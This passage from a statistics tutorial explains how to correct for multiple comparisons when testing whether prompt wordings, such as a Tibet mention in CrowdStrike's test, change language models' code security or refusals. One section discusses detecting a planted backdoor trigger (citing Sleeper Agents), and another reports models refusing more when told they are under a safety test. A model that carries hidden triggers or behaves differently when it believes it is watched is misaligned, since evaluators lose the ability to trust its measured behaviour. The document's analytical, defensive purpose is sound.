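Without a correction, six of the eight comparisons are significant. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, which leaves two. Holm's procedure leaves the first three and stops at the fourth, because its p-value of 0.026 is above the threshold of 0.0100.

To apply Benjamini–Hochberg, the tester works up from the bottom of the table. The eighth, seventh and sixth p-values are too large, but the fifth is below its threshold, so the tester declares the first five results real, including the fourth, whose p-value is 0.001 above its own threshold. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides the thresholds by about 2.7 and keeps only the first result, fewer than even Bonferroni keeps.

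The 5% false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole, so the chance that any one of the five results is false may be higher or lower than 5%. Results with the weakest evidence are more likely to be false than the one with the strongest.

How much the choice of procedure matters depends on how many effects are real and how strong they are. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores, and 33 were significant without a correction. All 33 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, and 26 did under Holm.

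### The Tibet result after correction

CrowdStrike's percentages correspond to 68 vulnerable programs out of 250 with the Tibet wording, against about 48 at baseline. The p-value reconstructed earlier from these counts was about 0.03 in an unpaired test. The Bonferroni threshold for 120 comparisons is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, so the difference is far from significant after correction. To reach that threshold in the same test, the vulnerability rate with the Tibet wording would have had to be about 33%.

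The other procedures depend on all 120 p-values, but they are unlikely to help. Benjamini–Hochberg would count a p-value of 0.03 as significant only if at least 72 of the 120 wordings had p-values that low. CrowdStrike reports significant deviations for "several modifiers", which probably means fewer than 72.

Analysing the raw data in pairs could give a stronger or weaker result, depending partly on how much the wording's effect varies between tasks. If the wording adds the same risk to every task and ρ is 0.6, as assumed earlier, the p-value is about 0.001, which is still above the Bonferroni threshold. If ρ is 0.8, the p-value falls to about 0.00001 and the result passes easily.

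The size of the correction depends on how CrowdStrike chose its example. A tester who had chosen the Tibet control system as the one comparison of interest before collecting any answers could fairly use the 5% threshold. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2025) calls the result "genuinely concerning" but writes that the report "might be cherry-picking" its most extreme results. He notes that the report gives a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet without the control system, and he assumes that those rates were not as bad.

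CrowdStrike's own summary supports this suspicion. In it, CrowdStrike says that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severely vulnerable code "by up to 50%", and it describes the Tibet figure as an increase of almost 50%. The Tibet wording therefore presumably had the highest rate of the 120, or close to it. Choosing the most striking example is normal in a blog post, but the result then needs to be corrected for all 120.

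The claim about several modifiers is harder to assess. Chance alone would give about six significant results at the 5% level, and "several" might mean six or thirty. The firm names Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, which is some evidence of a pattern, because false positives should be scattered across all the wordings. But six of the eight places and groups on its list are politically sensitive in China, so many chance findings would also mention one of them. A table of all 120 rates would resolve most of this uncertainty.

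### When every condition shares one baseline

CrowdStrike's 120 comparisons all use the same baseline. If the 250 baseline answers happen to include unusually few vulnerable programs, every other wording looks worse.

About 2% of the time, the baseline rate will come out at least two standard errors, or 5 points, too low. When it is exactly 5 points too low, about 26 of the 120 wordings would look significantly worse even if none had any effect. If the baseline is exactly right, the expected number of false positives is less than one. The average over many experiments is still six, but the false positives are concentrated in fewer experiments, so the probability of at least one falls from 99.8% to about 80%.

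*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it includes every p-value. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming problems, once with a neutral prompt and once with each of 18 user personas, which combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. The model solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and fewer with every persona, by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the differences had p-values below 0.05. Only one, for a junior non-binary developer from India (p = 0.0007), remained significant after correction, whether by Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg.

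All 18 personas scored below the neutral prompt, which is weak evidence that personas lower Gemini's accuracy. The probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 262,144 if the comparisons were independent, with each persona equally likely to score above or below the neutral prompt. But they share a baseline, so one high score by chance on the neutral prompt could produce the whole pattern. If the personas had no effect, each of the 19 prompts would be equally likely to score highest, and the neutral prompt would do so one time in 19, or about 5%.

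In the same experiment, the drop in a maintainability score was far too large to be explained by luck in the baseline. Code from the neutral prompt averaged 75.6, with a standard error of about 0.3, and code from the persona prompts scored 2.1 to 9.7 points lower. A systematic difference could explain the drop, because all 18 persona prompts describe the user and the neutral one doesn't. A placebo description with no demographic details would show how much of the drop comes from having any description at all.

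The team repeated the test on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. This time all 18 personas scored higher than the neutral prompt, by 3.4 to 5.7 points, and all 18 differences remained statistically significant after every correction. But the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer. It left 275 answers unfinished with the neutral prompt, compared with 177 to 228 with each persona.

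The published rates match counts out of all 1,055 problems, so the lost answers apparently counted as failures. Among finished answers, the neutral prompt's success rate was 49.6%, and the personas' rates were between 50.1% and 52.0%. This comparison is also imperfect, because most of the lost answers were to hard problems. Still, much of the personas' apparent benefit seems to come from the baseline's lost answers. Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot reveal a fault in the baseline that affects every comparison.

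### More baseline draws and Dunnett's test

The simplest protection against an unlucky baseline is to sample it more often. If the baseline has n₀ answers and each of k conditions has n, the variance of each difference is proportional to

1/n + 1/n₀

For a fixed total of kn + n₀ answers, this is smallest when n₀ = n√k. With 120 conditions, √k is about 11, so the baseline should have about 11 times as many answers as each condition.

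CrowdStrike drew five answers per task for every wording, including the baseline. Drawing 55 per task for the baseline would have added 2,500 answers to 30,250, an increase of 8%. Under the simplifying assumption that answers are independent, this would have reduced the standard error of each wording's difference from the baseline from 3.5 to 2.6 points. Getting the same precision by sampling every wording more often would have taken over 80% more answers. The larger baseline would also have made the comparisons nearly independent, reducing the correlation between any two from 0.5 to about 0.08. The tester should interleave the extra draws with those for the other conditions.

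Charles Dunnett developed a test in 1955 for comparing several treatments with one control. It works as follows:

1. For each condition, divide its difference from the baseline by the standard error of that difference.
2. Work out how large the largest of these ratios would tend to be if no condition had any effect, taking into account that they all share a baseline.
3. Declare a difference real if its ratio exceeds the value that the largest one would exceed only 5% of the time.

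Dunnett's test controls the family-wise error rate. It is less strict than Bonferroni because it uses the known relationship between the comparisons instead of allowing for the worst case. It assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve and are equally noisy in every condition.

With 120 conditions and equal numbers of answers, Dunnett's threshold is about 3.3 standard errors, compared with 3.5 for Bonferroni. This would lower the gap CrowdStrike needed from about 14 points to about 13. When it counts only increases, Dunnett's test gives the Tibet result an adjusted p-value of about 0.3. This means that if no wording had any effect and all answers were independent, the largest of the 120 increases, measured in standard errors, would be at least as large as Tibet's in about three in ten experiments.

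### Shuffling to find the largest chance difference

A permutation test can do the same job without assuming a bell curve. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed the general approach in 1993. For a grid like CrowdStrike's, a tester could use these steps:

1. Calculate how much each of the 120 wordings differs from the baseline.
2. Within each task, shuffle the sets of five answers among the 121 wordings, including the baseline.
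3. Recalculate all 120 differences and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 shuffles.
5. For each wording, count the shuffles whose largest difference is at least as big as the wording's real one. Add 1 and divide by 10,000 to get its adjusted p-value.

Each shuffle keeps the tasks separate and uses one baseline for all the comparisons, so the adjusted p-values automatically account for differences between tasks and for the shared baseline. The shuffles simulate the case where none of the wordings has any effect. If a few wordings have strong effects, their answers get mixed in with the others and can distort the threshold for the rest.

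Rahul and colleagues used a version of this method on 738 pairs of identities. They had language models rate the personality and mood of 10,000 invented Indian personas, and looked for pairs whose combined effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. They fitted a regression containing only the separate effects. To create a dataset in which the effects simply add, they kept each persona's predicted ratings and randomly flipped the signs of the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted ratings. They did this 2,000 times, recorded the largest standardised departure from the sum each time, and flagged a real pair only if its departure exceeded 95% of those maximums. The method assumes that the residuals are independent between personas and as likely to be positive as negative.

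On artificial data with no combined effects, the method flagged at least one pair in 4.7% or 8.7% of datasets, depending on how the researchers summarised the answers, against a target of 5%. When they rounded the answers to a four- or five-point scale, it flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets, partly because rounding itself creates small combined effects.

One common rule flags a pair of identities if the pair lies further from the average than either identity does alone. To judge significance, testers shuffle identities among all the personas, which removes the separate effects of each identity as well as the combined ones. In tests on datasets with no combined effects, this rule flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. A shuffle should remove only the effect being tested.

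On real answers from 13 open models, the paper's method flagged an average of 22 pairs and the common rule flagged 52. Both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs.

### Which tests belong to the same family

Every correction depends on the number of tests, m, so testers have to decide which tests to count. A sensible family includes every result the tester could have presented as the same finding. If the headline is that a model writes worse code for some group, the family includes every group tested. If the tester would have published the same headline about any of three models, the family includes the tests of all three, and CrowdStrike's 120 comparisons would become 360. Booz Allen's design has 26 altered prompts, five models and two languages, which makes 260 comparisons with the base prompt. If there were no real differences, testing at the 5% level would produce about 13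 false positives.

Each outcome measured also adds to the number of comparisons. A tester who measures vulnerabilities, refusals and code length has three chances to find a difference for every wording. Outcomes can form separate families if they support separate claims, such as "refuses more often" and "writes less secure code", and if the tester reports both regardless of the results.

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested four models in six languages to see whether they refused more requests when told in a note that the conversation was a safety test. This gave 24 comparisons for harmful requests and 24 for harmless ones, and they applied Holm's procedure to each set separately. For harmful requests, 23 of the 24 increases were significant.

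In Bengali, Gemma-3-27B refused nine harmless requests with the note that it didn't refuse without it, and the reverse never happened. The p-value for this 9-to-0 split is about 0.004 before the Holm correction and 0.08 after it. The published confidence interval for the increase in refusals, 2.0 to 7.5 points, still excludes zero because the researchers didn't adjust the intervals. A reader who looks only at the intervals would therefore count more significant results than the adjusted tests support.

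Other researchers group their tests differently. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) treated all 605 of its tests as one family, with one test for each combination of 11 models, 11 life events and five personality traits. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrected for the many words tested within each comparison, but not across its nine domains, models or metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive.

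Sorokovikova and colleagues corrected only for the number of pairs within each type of persona, which was six for ethnicity, three for migrant type and one for sex. The comparison of male and female personas therefore got no correction, although the researchers made it 72 times, once for each combination of model and subject. A Bonferroni correction across all 720 tests would have required a p-value below 0.00007. Either choice is defensible if the reader knows about it. *More Than Just Style* (2026) sets a good standard by stating the size of every family of tests and giving both raw and adjusted p-values.

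### Choosing the family after seeing the results

The guarantees hold only if the tester chooses the family without looking at the results. If the Tibet wording had a p-value of 0.004, it would fail in a family of 120, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0004. But a tester who decided afterwards that the family was the eight places and groups on the list would have a threshold of 0.00625, and Tibet would pass. The family of eight might have been a reasonable choice if the tester had made it beforehand.

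Splitting a grid into small families causes a similar problem. If a tester divides 120 wordings into ten topics of 12 and corrects each topic separately, each topic has up to a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive. If the topics are independent, the chance of a false positive in at least one of them can reach about 40%. This is fine if the tester reports all ten results separately, but misleading if the report mentions only the topic that produced a positive result.

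With Benjamini–Hochberg, a tester can also cheat by adding obvious differences to the family. If the smallest p-value among 20 wordings is 0.03, it fails, because its threshold is 0.0025. If the tester adds 80 comparisons with obvious differences, such as answers in Chinese and English to political questions, 0.03 becomes the 81st smallest of 100 and its threshold rises to 0.0405. It now passes, although the evidence about that wording hasn't changed. Obvious and doubtful effects therefore belong in separate families unless they bear on the same claim.

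The best protection is to write down the family of comparisons before collecting the answers. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether five models treat job, loan and medical applications differently when only the applicant's name changes. The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering three domains, four groups and three question formats, and corrected them together with Benjamini–Hochberg. None was significant. Before correction, Black applicants' ratings were higher by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This result is unremarkable by itself, because about two of 36 intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. The researchers later ran five more experiments and reported them separately instead of adding them to the 36.

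For large grids, *Beyond Third-Person Audits* recommends hierarchical control of the false discovery rate, which Yekutieli described in 2008. The tester first tests whole groups of conditions, such as all wordings that mention Tibet, and then tests individual wordings only in groups that show a significant difference. This suits CrowdStrike's question better than 120 separate tests, because CrowdStrike's theory is about Tibet in general rather than Tibetan control systems in particular. The tester needs a way to combine results across the wordings in a group, and a single statistical model of the whole grid can do this. Any individual wording the tester picks out still needs to be confirmed on new data.

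## Analysing the whole grid in one model

Testing 120 wordings separately leaves only 250 answers for each test, and running so many tests requires a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The alternative is to run fewer tests and use more of the data in each.

### Pooling the wordings that share a phrase

CrowdStrike's lists contain 13 named organisations, 11 general contexts such as "for a financial institution", and 8 places or groups such as "based in Tibet". CrowdStrike doesn't describe how it paired them. If it combined each general context, or none, with each place or group, or none, there would be 12 × 9 = 108 wordings. Adding the 13 named organisations, each used alone, gives 121, which matches CrowdStrike's total. Each place or group would then appear in 12 wordings and have 3,000 answers, instead of the 250 for a single wording.

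A pooled contrast compares averages over such sets of wordings. For Tibet, the tester takes the average rate of vulnerable code over the 12 Tibet wordings and subtracts the average over the same 12 contexts with no place. The contexts cancel out, so the result doesn't mix the effect of Tibet with that of an industrial control system, as the published figure does. Subtracting the average over the 12 "based in the USA" wordings instead would also control for the effect of naming a place.

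If all answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would fall from 3.5 points to √(2 × 0.19 × 0.81/3,000), or 1.0 point. There would also be 8 comparisons instead of 120, which would raise the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0004 to 0.006. An average increase of about 3 points would then be significant, compared with about 14 points for a single wording.

The real gain is smaller because the 3,000 answers still cover only 50 tasks. If we again assume that ρ is 0.6 and that the effect of Tibet varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for one wording is 3.7 points. Pooling reduces it to 1.1 if Tibet's effect on a task in one context is unrelated to its effect in another, but only to 2.9 if the effect on each task is the same in all 12 contexts. In the second case, the increase would have to be about 8 points.

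Pooling can also hide a narrow effect. If only the Tibetan control system had an effect, its 8.2 points would average out to 0.7 over the 12 wordings. But CrowdStrike suggests that the model associates certain names with bad things, which would mean worse code in every context. The pooled contrast tests that explanation better than any single wording does. A tester could also examine it with one planned contrast between the six phrases that are politically sensitive in China and the same contexts in the USA.

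### Testing whether anything differs

A joint test, also called an omnibus test, checks for any differences among a set of conditions. One simple version divides each condition's difference by its standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. With 120 independent comparisons and no real effects, the sum averages 120 and exceeds 147 only 5% of the time.

Suppose that many wordings have small effects, so that the squares average 1.5 instead of 1. The sum is then 180, which has a p-value of about 0.0003, even if none of the 120 differences reaches the 3.5 standard errors that Bonferroni requires. The joint test can succeed here because it adds up evidence that is too weak to count separately. It does badly when only one wording has an effect. If that difference is 4 standard errors, Bonferroni detects it, but the joint test probably misses it because the sum is only about 135.

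Comparisons that share a baseline aren't independent, so testers need tests that allow for this. The shuffling procedure described earlier works if the tester records the sum of the squared differences from each shuffle instead of the largest difference. Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test, works when there is one yes-or-no result per task and condition. Garg and colleagues used it to test whether a model was equally likely to refuse the same prompts under five cues.

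Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests all the conditions jointly. It compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over after removing the average difficulty of each question. In 2,000 simulated comparisons of four equally good models, separate tests of the six pairs gave at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, while the joint test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time. On real data from six small models and 1,497 questions, the joint test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when it ignored which answers belonged to the same question. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards.

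A significant joint test doesn't identify the condition responsible, so the tester still needs corrected comparisons to find it. Because almost any change of wording has some effect, a grid of 120 harmless phrases would also give a significant result with enough data. It is fairer to test jointly whether the identity phrases differ from each other more than placebo phrases do.

### A joint test of 78 differences

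In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had pairs of AI agents play a game in which one agent can give up a reward to discover a danger facing the other and then post a warning. The experiment compared anonymous warnings with warnings that showed who wrote them. It covered 13 open-weight models and six measures of behaviour, which gave 78 differences to test. None was significant after a Holm correction, but a joint test had a p-value below 0.0001.

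The separate tests could not have produced a significant result, so this is not a fair example of a joint test finding what separate tests miss. Each model played three batches of 15 games per condition, and Malenfant tested each difference by flipping its sign in every possible combination of batches. Three batches allow only eight combinations, and flipping all three gives a difference of the same size as the original, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25.

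The joint test avoided this limit by flipping each model's batches separately, which gave it 39 batches to flip. That is valid only if the batches are independent. When Malenfant flipped all the models together within each batch, to allow for anything the models had in common, the p-value rose to 0.25. That is again the lowest value possible, so the stricter test provides no evidence either way.

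The batches may not have been independent. For four of the models, naming the author changed at least one measure, and the changes on all six measures matched across all three batches to within rounding. Separate batches of 15 games would rarely agree so closely, so these may have been near-copies of the same games. If so, flipping the batches separately would treat one chance difference as three confirmations and make the p-value too low.

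In the study, naming the author reduced unsafe choices by 20 points in one small Qwen model and increased them by 12 points in an OLMo model. Such opposite changes offset each other in a pooled average, but both add to the sum of squares in a joint test. A pooled contrast is therefore better when the theory predicts a direction, and a joint test is better otherwise.

### A regression for the whole grid

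A mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate every condition's effect at once while allowing for differences between tasks. If p is the probability that the language model writes a vulnerable program for task t under condition c, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β_c + u_t + w_tc

- The left side is the log-odds. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so effects can be added together.
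- α is the log-odds at baseline for a task of average difficulty.
- β_c is the average effect of condition c. It is zero for the baseline.
- u_t is how much riskier task t is than the average task, whatever the condition.
- w_tc is how far task t's result under condition c departs from what the other terms predict. It is large if the Tibet wording makes database code worse but leaves cryptography alone.

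The u and w terms are random effects, assumed to come from bell curves centred on zero. The software estimates the width of each curve. In R, the formula is `vulnerable ~ condition + (1 | task) + (1 | task:condition)`.

A β of 0.47 raises a 19% risk to 27%, a 50% risk to 61% and a 2% risk to 3%. For a grid like CrowdStrike's, the tester can split β into an effect of the context, an effect of the place and an extra effect of the particular pairing. The place effect is then a pooled contrast. To check whether the pairings matter, the tester can use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the regression fits with and without the pairing effects. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) uses such a test to show that the languages that were hard for one model were not equally hard for others.

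In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were close to simple averages and had narrower confidence intervals, but required more assumptions. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables of penguins and a set of logic questions, but their answers to the same question were more consistent in the penguin set.

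### What happens without the task-by-condition term

Suppose the Tibet wording makes some tasks riskier and others safer, with no effect on average. A grid of 50 tasks may by chance contain more of the tasks that the wording makes riskier. Without w, the regression counts each draw from those tasks as independent evidence about the wording's average effect, so its standard error is too small.

With the figures assumed above, a rough calculation gives a false positive rate of 19% with five draws per task and 44% with 20. The rate rises because extra draws measure the effect on these particular tasks more precisely, and the regression treats that as precision about tasks in general.

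*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) reports the same pattern in simulated psychology experiments. Leaving out the corresponding term gave false positives in 17% of datasets with 4 repeats, 27% with 8 and 40% with 16. Including it reduced the rate to about 6% in each case.

*Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, describes the usual objection that extra terms of this kind can make a test miss real effects. In Barr's simulations with 16 repeats, the simpler model detected 92% of real effects and the fuller one 66%. After Barr adjusted for their different false positive rates, the figures were 65% and 62%, so nearly all of the simpler model's advantage came from its higher false positive rate.

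The term is easy to leave out by accident. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) offers a short R formula with random effects for sessions and items, but the formula does not let the effect of the condition vary by session or item. The text below it warns that such terms may be needed, but someone who copies only the formula will miss that. Malenfant's own regression does not let the effect of naming authors vary between batches. It gives intervals that exclude zero for two models. One of these intervals is −32 to −9 points, for a model whose exact test had a p-value of 0.25.

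Leaving out u causes the opposite problem. When Mandujano Reyes included a term for each subject but none for each question, the standard error of the differences between models rose from 1.3 to 1.6 points. Software can also drop a term without making it obvious. In one of his simulations, it estimated the variation between groups of questions as exactly zero, although he had built that variation into the data. Testers should check the estimated widths before trusting the p-values.

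The bell curve for w can also fit poorly. Luettgau and colleagues, who developed HiBayES at the UK AI Security Institute, found that on a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, language models usually passed either all or none of their attempts at a task. A beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success probability for each combination of task and setting from a more flexible curve, predicted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. Security flaws may well follow the same pattern if some tasks nearly always produce them.

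### Pulling extreme results towards the average

The regression above estimates each β separately, so 120 conditions still need a correction. A hierarchical model adds the assumption that the conditions' true effects also come from a common distribution, with an average of μ and a standard deviation of τ. If condition c has a measured effect of y with a standard error of s, its new estimate is

μ + (y − μ) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

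Partial pooling, or shrinkage, moves each condition's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the measurement is noisier or the conditions are more alike.

The table shows what the formula gives for the Tibet result of +8.2 points (standard error 3.7), assuming the average effect across all wordings is +1. The first column shows how spread out the 120 measured effects would be in each case if their errors were independent.

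| Spread of measured effects | True spread (τ) | Estimate for Tibet | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.8 to 6.1 |
| 6.2 | 5 | 5.7 | −0.2 to 11.5 |
| 10.7 | 10 | 7.3 | 0.5 to 14.1 |

Without pooling or correction, the interval is about 1 to 15 points. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimate at 8.2 and widens the interval to between −5 and 21. Both shrinkage and Bonferroni make a claim about Tibet harder to support, but shrinkage does it by lowering the estimate, which makes sense if Tibet was picked for having one of the highest rates. Shrinkage also changes little if the wordings really differ a lot, whereas the Bonferroni threshold for 120 tests is always the same.

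Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that a hierarchical model makes corrections mostly unnecessary. They note that true effects are rarely exactly zero, and they worry more about getting an effect's direction or size wrong. One of their examples uses experiments on exam coaching in eight schools. The largest measured gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the hierarchical model reduced that estimate to 11.

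They then simulated eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. Uncorrected comparisons found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. Only 63% of the significant uncorrected differences were in the right direction, compared with 89% for the hierarchical model.

Luettgau and colleagues likewise say that HiBayES needs no correction because it estimates all the effects together. Whether this holds depends on the prior, the distribution the tester assumes for each unknown before seeing the data. In one of their examples, the prior for the spread between benchmarks is concentrated below about 0.2 in log-odds. With thousands of answers per benchmark, the data could outweigh it. A tester who used the same prior with 250 answers per condition might get a very different result. At a baseline of 19%, a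 spread of 0.1 is only about 1.5 percentage points, and it would shrink an 8-point departure from the average to about 1 point.

They also conclude that two language models perform equally well if one's interval lies inside the other's. Applied to a grid, that rule would too easily count a condition as equal to the baseline, since a condition with few answers has a wide interval that may well contain the baseline's.

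### One planted trigger among many ordinary conditions

Backdoors are the strongest case against shrinkage. Someone who plants a trigger probably wants one phrase to have a large effect and everything else to look normal, as with the year 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*. When the other 119 conditions show no effect, a hierarchical model estimates that large effects are rare and shrinks the real one.

*On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) gives an extreme example with 1,000 quantities, of which 990 are zero and 10 are six standard errors above zero. It reports that James–Stein estimation, a classic shrinkage method, completely shrinks away the ten real effects. The formula would reduce each from 6 standard errors to about 1.6. A Bonferroni correction would detect nearly all of them.

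The same thing can happen in CrowdStrike's grid. Suppose one phrase has a measured effect of +15 points, with a standard error of 3.7, and the other 119 have no effect. The p-value is about 0.00005, well below the Bonferroni threshold. But the estimated τ is only about 1.4 points, so the hierarchical model shrinks the effect to about 2 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.4. The model would also shrink an effect of 40 points, by roughly half, but its interval would still exclude zero.

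Gelman and colleagues partly concede this, saying that false discovery rate methods may make particular sense in fields like genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. A search for planted triggers is more like the genetics case than like a comparison of eight schools with similar coaching programmes.

The usual reply is that the problem comes from the bell-curve prior rather than from pooling. A bell curve makes very large effects almost impossible when most effects are small. A mixture prior assumes that most conditions have no effect and a few, called triggers, have large ones. If one condition in 120 is a trigger, and trigger effects have a standard deviation of 30 points, the condition that measured +15 has a 77% probability of being a trigger, and if it is one, its estimated effect is nearly the full 15 points. The Tibet condition, at +8.2, has a probability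 of about 1%. If one condition in 20 is a trigger, the probabilities rise to 95% and 7%.

The horseshoe prior achieves something similar without dividing the conditions into two groups. It gives each condition its own scale, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, so most scales are small but a few can be very large. As a result, it tends to shrink each effect either almost completely or hardly at all. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) describes the horseshoe prior as a standard benchmark for problems with few real effects.

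Leaving large effects unshrunk can also produce unreliable estimates. If a condition has only a few usable answers and all of them are vulnerable, the data put no upper limit on its log-odds, and a horseshoe prior does little to restrain the estimate. *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* (2017) proposes a version of the prior that shrinks even the largest effects a little.

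Shrinkage also depends on which conditions the tester groups together. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) discusses relevance bias, the error that comes from adjusting a case using others that aren't comparable. Results for a retailer and an environmental charity may be of little use in estimating how a model treats Falun Gong. The tester can give the politically sensitive phrases their own average, so that the estimate for Tibet moves towards the average of a group that includes Taiwan and the Uyghurs instead of the average of all 120 wordings.

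Testers can cherry-pick these choices just as they can cherry-pick a family of tests. In the example above, the +15 result disappears under a bell-curve prior but is a probable backdoor under a mixture prior, so the tester has to choose the prior and the groups before seeing the answers.

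## How large a difference must be, and how many answers it takes to see it

The methods described so far help a tester decide whether a difference is real. Its size matters just as much to anyone choosing a model, and the same result can sound alarming or trivial depending on how that size is measured.

### One result in six measures

The table describes CrowdStrike's Tibet result, a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%.

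| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 27.2 − 19 | 8.2 points |
| Ratio of vulnerable code | 27.2 / 19 | 1.43, or 43% more |
| Ratio of secure code | 72.8 / 81 | 0.90, or 10% less |
| Odds ratio | (27.2/72.8) / (19/81) | 1.59 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √0.272 − 2 arcsin √0.19 | 0.20 |
| Cliff's delta | 0.272 − 0.19 | 0.08 |

The "almost 50%" in CrowdStrike's report is the second measure. The third is just as accurate but less striking.

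Odds are the number of vulnerable programs per secure one, so an odds ratio of 1.59 means that this number is 59% higher, not that vulnerable code is 59% more likely. Cohen's h measures the difference between two rates on a scale that is stretched near 0% and 100%, where a gap of a given size is easier to detect. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random answer from the first condition scores higher than a random answer from the second, minus the probability that it scores lower. With yes-or-no scores, it equals the difference between the two rates.

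The verbal labels for these measures are only conventions. Gupta and colleagues call a delta below 0.147 negligible, which would include the Tibet result. They call the fall in Gemini's maintainability score for a junior woman developer from Brazil large, because its delta is −0.48. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, under which the same fall would count as small.

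Odds ratios from paired tests are especially easy to misread. When the prompt included the persona of a junior non-binary developer from India, Gemini's success rate fell from 67.6% to 64.0%, and Gupta and colleagues give an odds ratio of 0.51. That ratio uses only the 118 problems, out of 1,055, that Gemini solved with one prompt and not the other: 40 with the persona and 78 without. The ordinary odds ratio, from all the problems, is 0.85, so reading 0.51 as a halved chance of success would overstate the persona's effect.

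The clearest report gives both rates, the difference in points and an interval for that difference, which should come from the same kind of analysis as the p-value. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed details such as religion or gender in job, loan and university applications and compared seven models' decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority, with a published interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points. The p-value from their paired test implies an interval about half as wide, from 4.4 to 7.6 points. The published intervals probably ignore the pairing, which would also explain why a third of them include zero even though every reported bias passed a corrected test.

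### Why +130% means little without a base

Booz Allen reports that Qwen3-Coder's average score rose by 130%, but readers can't tell how large that rise is without knowing the starting score. Its main report charts the models' scores without the government user on a scale from 0 to 3.5 but doesn't print the values. A 130% rise could take a score from 0.2 to 0.46 or from 1.5 to 3.45. If the score counted flaws per program, the first rise would mean one extra flaw in about every four programs, and the second would mean about two extra flaws in every program.

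A low baseline count also makes the percentage change unstable. Suppose the baseline programs contained 10 flaws and the same number of government programs contained 23, a rise of 130%. If flaws occur independently, the 95% interval runs from +9% to +383%. Had the baseline been 7 flaws instead of 10, the same 23 would be a rise of 229%. With 100 and 230 flaws, the interval runs only from +82% to +191%. Flaws tend to cluster in particular programs and tasks, so the true intervals would be wider.

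### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

Since almost any change of wording has some effect, a tester needs to decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter. One way to set this threshold is by harm. Each percentage point means 10 extra vulnerable programs per thousand. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same conversion for the biases they study, where 3 points is about 30 decisions per thousand applications, which they consider meaningful in hiring or lending. For code, the threshold depends on how much harm a flaw would do and how many flaws the company's reviewers would catch.

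Users can also judge the size of an identity effect by comparing it with the differences between models. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found rates of vulnerable code from 11.6% to 16.1% among the models that answered nearly every prompt, a range of 4.5 points. A company that wouldn't change models to avoid 2 extra flawed programs per hundred has little practical reason to worry about an identity effect of that size. Someone who suspects sabotage might still care, because a small effect aimed at one group would be evidence about the developer.

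The other basis for the limit is the spread among placebo prompts. If harmless phrases change the rate by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 95% of them change it by no more than 4 points. A smaller difference could be real and harmful, but the tester couldn't attribute it to identity. So if the limit based on harm is 3 points, a tester should use 3 points to claim that code for some group is riskier and 4 points to claim that identity is the reason. The spread should exclude sampling noise, which would otherwise raise the limit in tests with few answers.

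Justifications for published limits vary. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a limit of 5 points when checking whether eight models were equivalent, because the gap between those models and a better group was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for limits of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

### Testing against that limit

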